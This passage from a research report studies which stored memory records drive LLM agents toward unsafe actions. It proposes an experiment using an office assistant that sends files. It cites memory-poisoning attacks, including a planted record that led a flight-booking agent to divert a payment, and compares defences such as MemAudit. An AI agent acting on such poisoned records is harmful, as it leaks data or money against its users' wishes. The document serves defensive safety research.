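| Proactive interference | March, June or January, because all are outdated | Tested directly | Inferred |
| Fan effect | No single record; the agent combines details from several | Tested directly | Inferred |
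| Similarity | The rule worded most like the request | Tested directly | Inferred |
| Conflict | All four, because they disagree | Tested directly | Tested directly, in attacks |
| Repetition | June (auditor), if several emails quote it | Tested directly | Inferred |
| Apparent authority | Whichever rule carries an official label | Tested directly | Untested |
| Past success | The rule behind an earlier email that earned thanks | Inferred | Tested directly |

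The effects found in humans do not always point to a single record. A model may show both primacy and recency, which here favour different records. For proactive interference, Chattaraj and Raj saw early values return after few updates, which would favour January or March, while other tests found recent values, which would favour June. The fan effect predicts a false combination, such as sending the file to payroll because payroll appears in many true records about other documents.

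Similarity helps determine which records reach the prompt, but it is a poor predictor of their effect once there. In the household tasks, the correlation between a memory's similarity to the current situation and its effect on the result was −0.011, or practically zero. In DriftGuard's example of an attack on a flight-booking agent, a harmless record scored higher on relevance and attention than the one that led the agent to divert the payment, and only rewriting the harmful record stopped the leak.

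Conflict and frequent use are also weak predictors of which memory drives an unsafe action in an attack. Tan and colleagues deleted the same number of memories with each of several methods and measured how often the attack still worked, averaged over three models.

| Memories deleted | Question answering | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 81% |
| Chosen at random | 64% | 82% |
| Fetched most often | 64% | 71% |
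| Most in conflict with similar memories | 64% | 75% |
| Chosen by MemAudit | 3% | 0% |

MemAudit combines the effect of removing a memory with how badly it fits the rest of the store. It did far better than conflict or frequency alone, though the averages do not show how much each part contributed. Conflict can fail as a warning because a lone outdated record conflicts with nothing. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) compared two ways of deciding when to act, using a simulation without a language model. Stopping whenever conflicting evidence was closely balanced left 19.2% of cases unsafe, while checking until an action was safe under every remaining interpretation left 2.6%.

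Repetition is a more promising predictor for ordinary records. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tests interference on the premise that a memory's earlier support should affect how easily new evidence replaces it. This makes sense when the support comes from independent sources. Five emails quoting the June rule add no evidence that it still applies, but an agent may treat them as if they did.

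Ding and colleagues found that apparent authority strongly affected which preferences agents adopted in their tests, and Fitch found that labels outweighed position by about four to one. Neither study measured harmful actions. The best direct evidence of what leads to unsafe behaviour is for past success, but it comes from memories and ratings that researchers had deliberately skewed.

### An experiment to compare the predictors

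These results come from different models, tasks and measures, so they cannot be ranked. A single experiment could compare them by giving the office assistant many different requests to send a file, each with eight records in the prompt.

| What to vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| Place of the current rule | First, middle or last |
| Outdated rules | One, one repeated four times, or four different ones |
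| Fan of payroll | Three records about one kind of document, or one record about each of three kinds |
| Hazard | The file contains public details, or bank details |

Neutral records would fill any empty positions. The middle position is needed because a model that favours both ends equally would show no difference between first and last. Repeating one outdated rule helps separate the effect of more records from the effect of more versions. Payroll appears in three records in both fan settings, so extra mentions of its name cannot explain a difference between the settings. Experimenters should rotate the teams' names through the roles and assign official labels and notes of past success to records at random.

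If the agent sends a file to payroll, and payroll was never allowed to receive files, this suggests that the agent wrongly combined separate memories rather than followed an outdated rule. Varying how much harm a mistake would cause shows whether the agent is more careful when the stakes are higher. If it is, its rate of harmless mistakes will overstate its rate of serious ones.

The settings make 36 combinations (3 × 3 × 2 × 2). To detect a rise in unsafe actions from 10% to 20% between two of them, with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of success, each needs about

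(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 196 trials

With 200 trials each, the experiment needs 7,200 in total. Comparisons that use all the trials can detect smaller differences. For example, each fan setting would have 3,600 trials, enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 12%.

The 200 trials have to be independent. Running 20 scenarios ten times each also gives 200 results, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to agree. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, those 200 results carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

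The investigator would next measure which records caused the actions. For a random sample of the prompts, they would rerun the unchanged prompt, then replace each of the eight records in turn with a neutral one, and then do the same for each of the 28 possible pairs. That makes 37 versions of each prompt. Twenty runs of each version would be enough to notice a fall in the rate of unsafe actions from 80% to 30%, but not from 20% to 10%. When one rule appears four times, the investigator also has to replace all four copies together, because replacing a pair would still leave two.

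The investigator can then use each predictor to predict which record will have the most influence, and count how often the prediction is right on scenarios not used to set up that predictor. Random guessing would be right one time in eight. Position, the number of old versions and fan are worth adding to a safety monitor only if they improve on predictions from similarity, conflict, repetition, authority and past success.

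This version of the experiment puts the records into the prompt by hand, so it covers only the use stage. Repeating it with a live search would show which records reach the prompt. The search should fetch a varying number of records so that the log can also help measure their influence.
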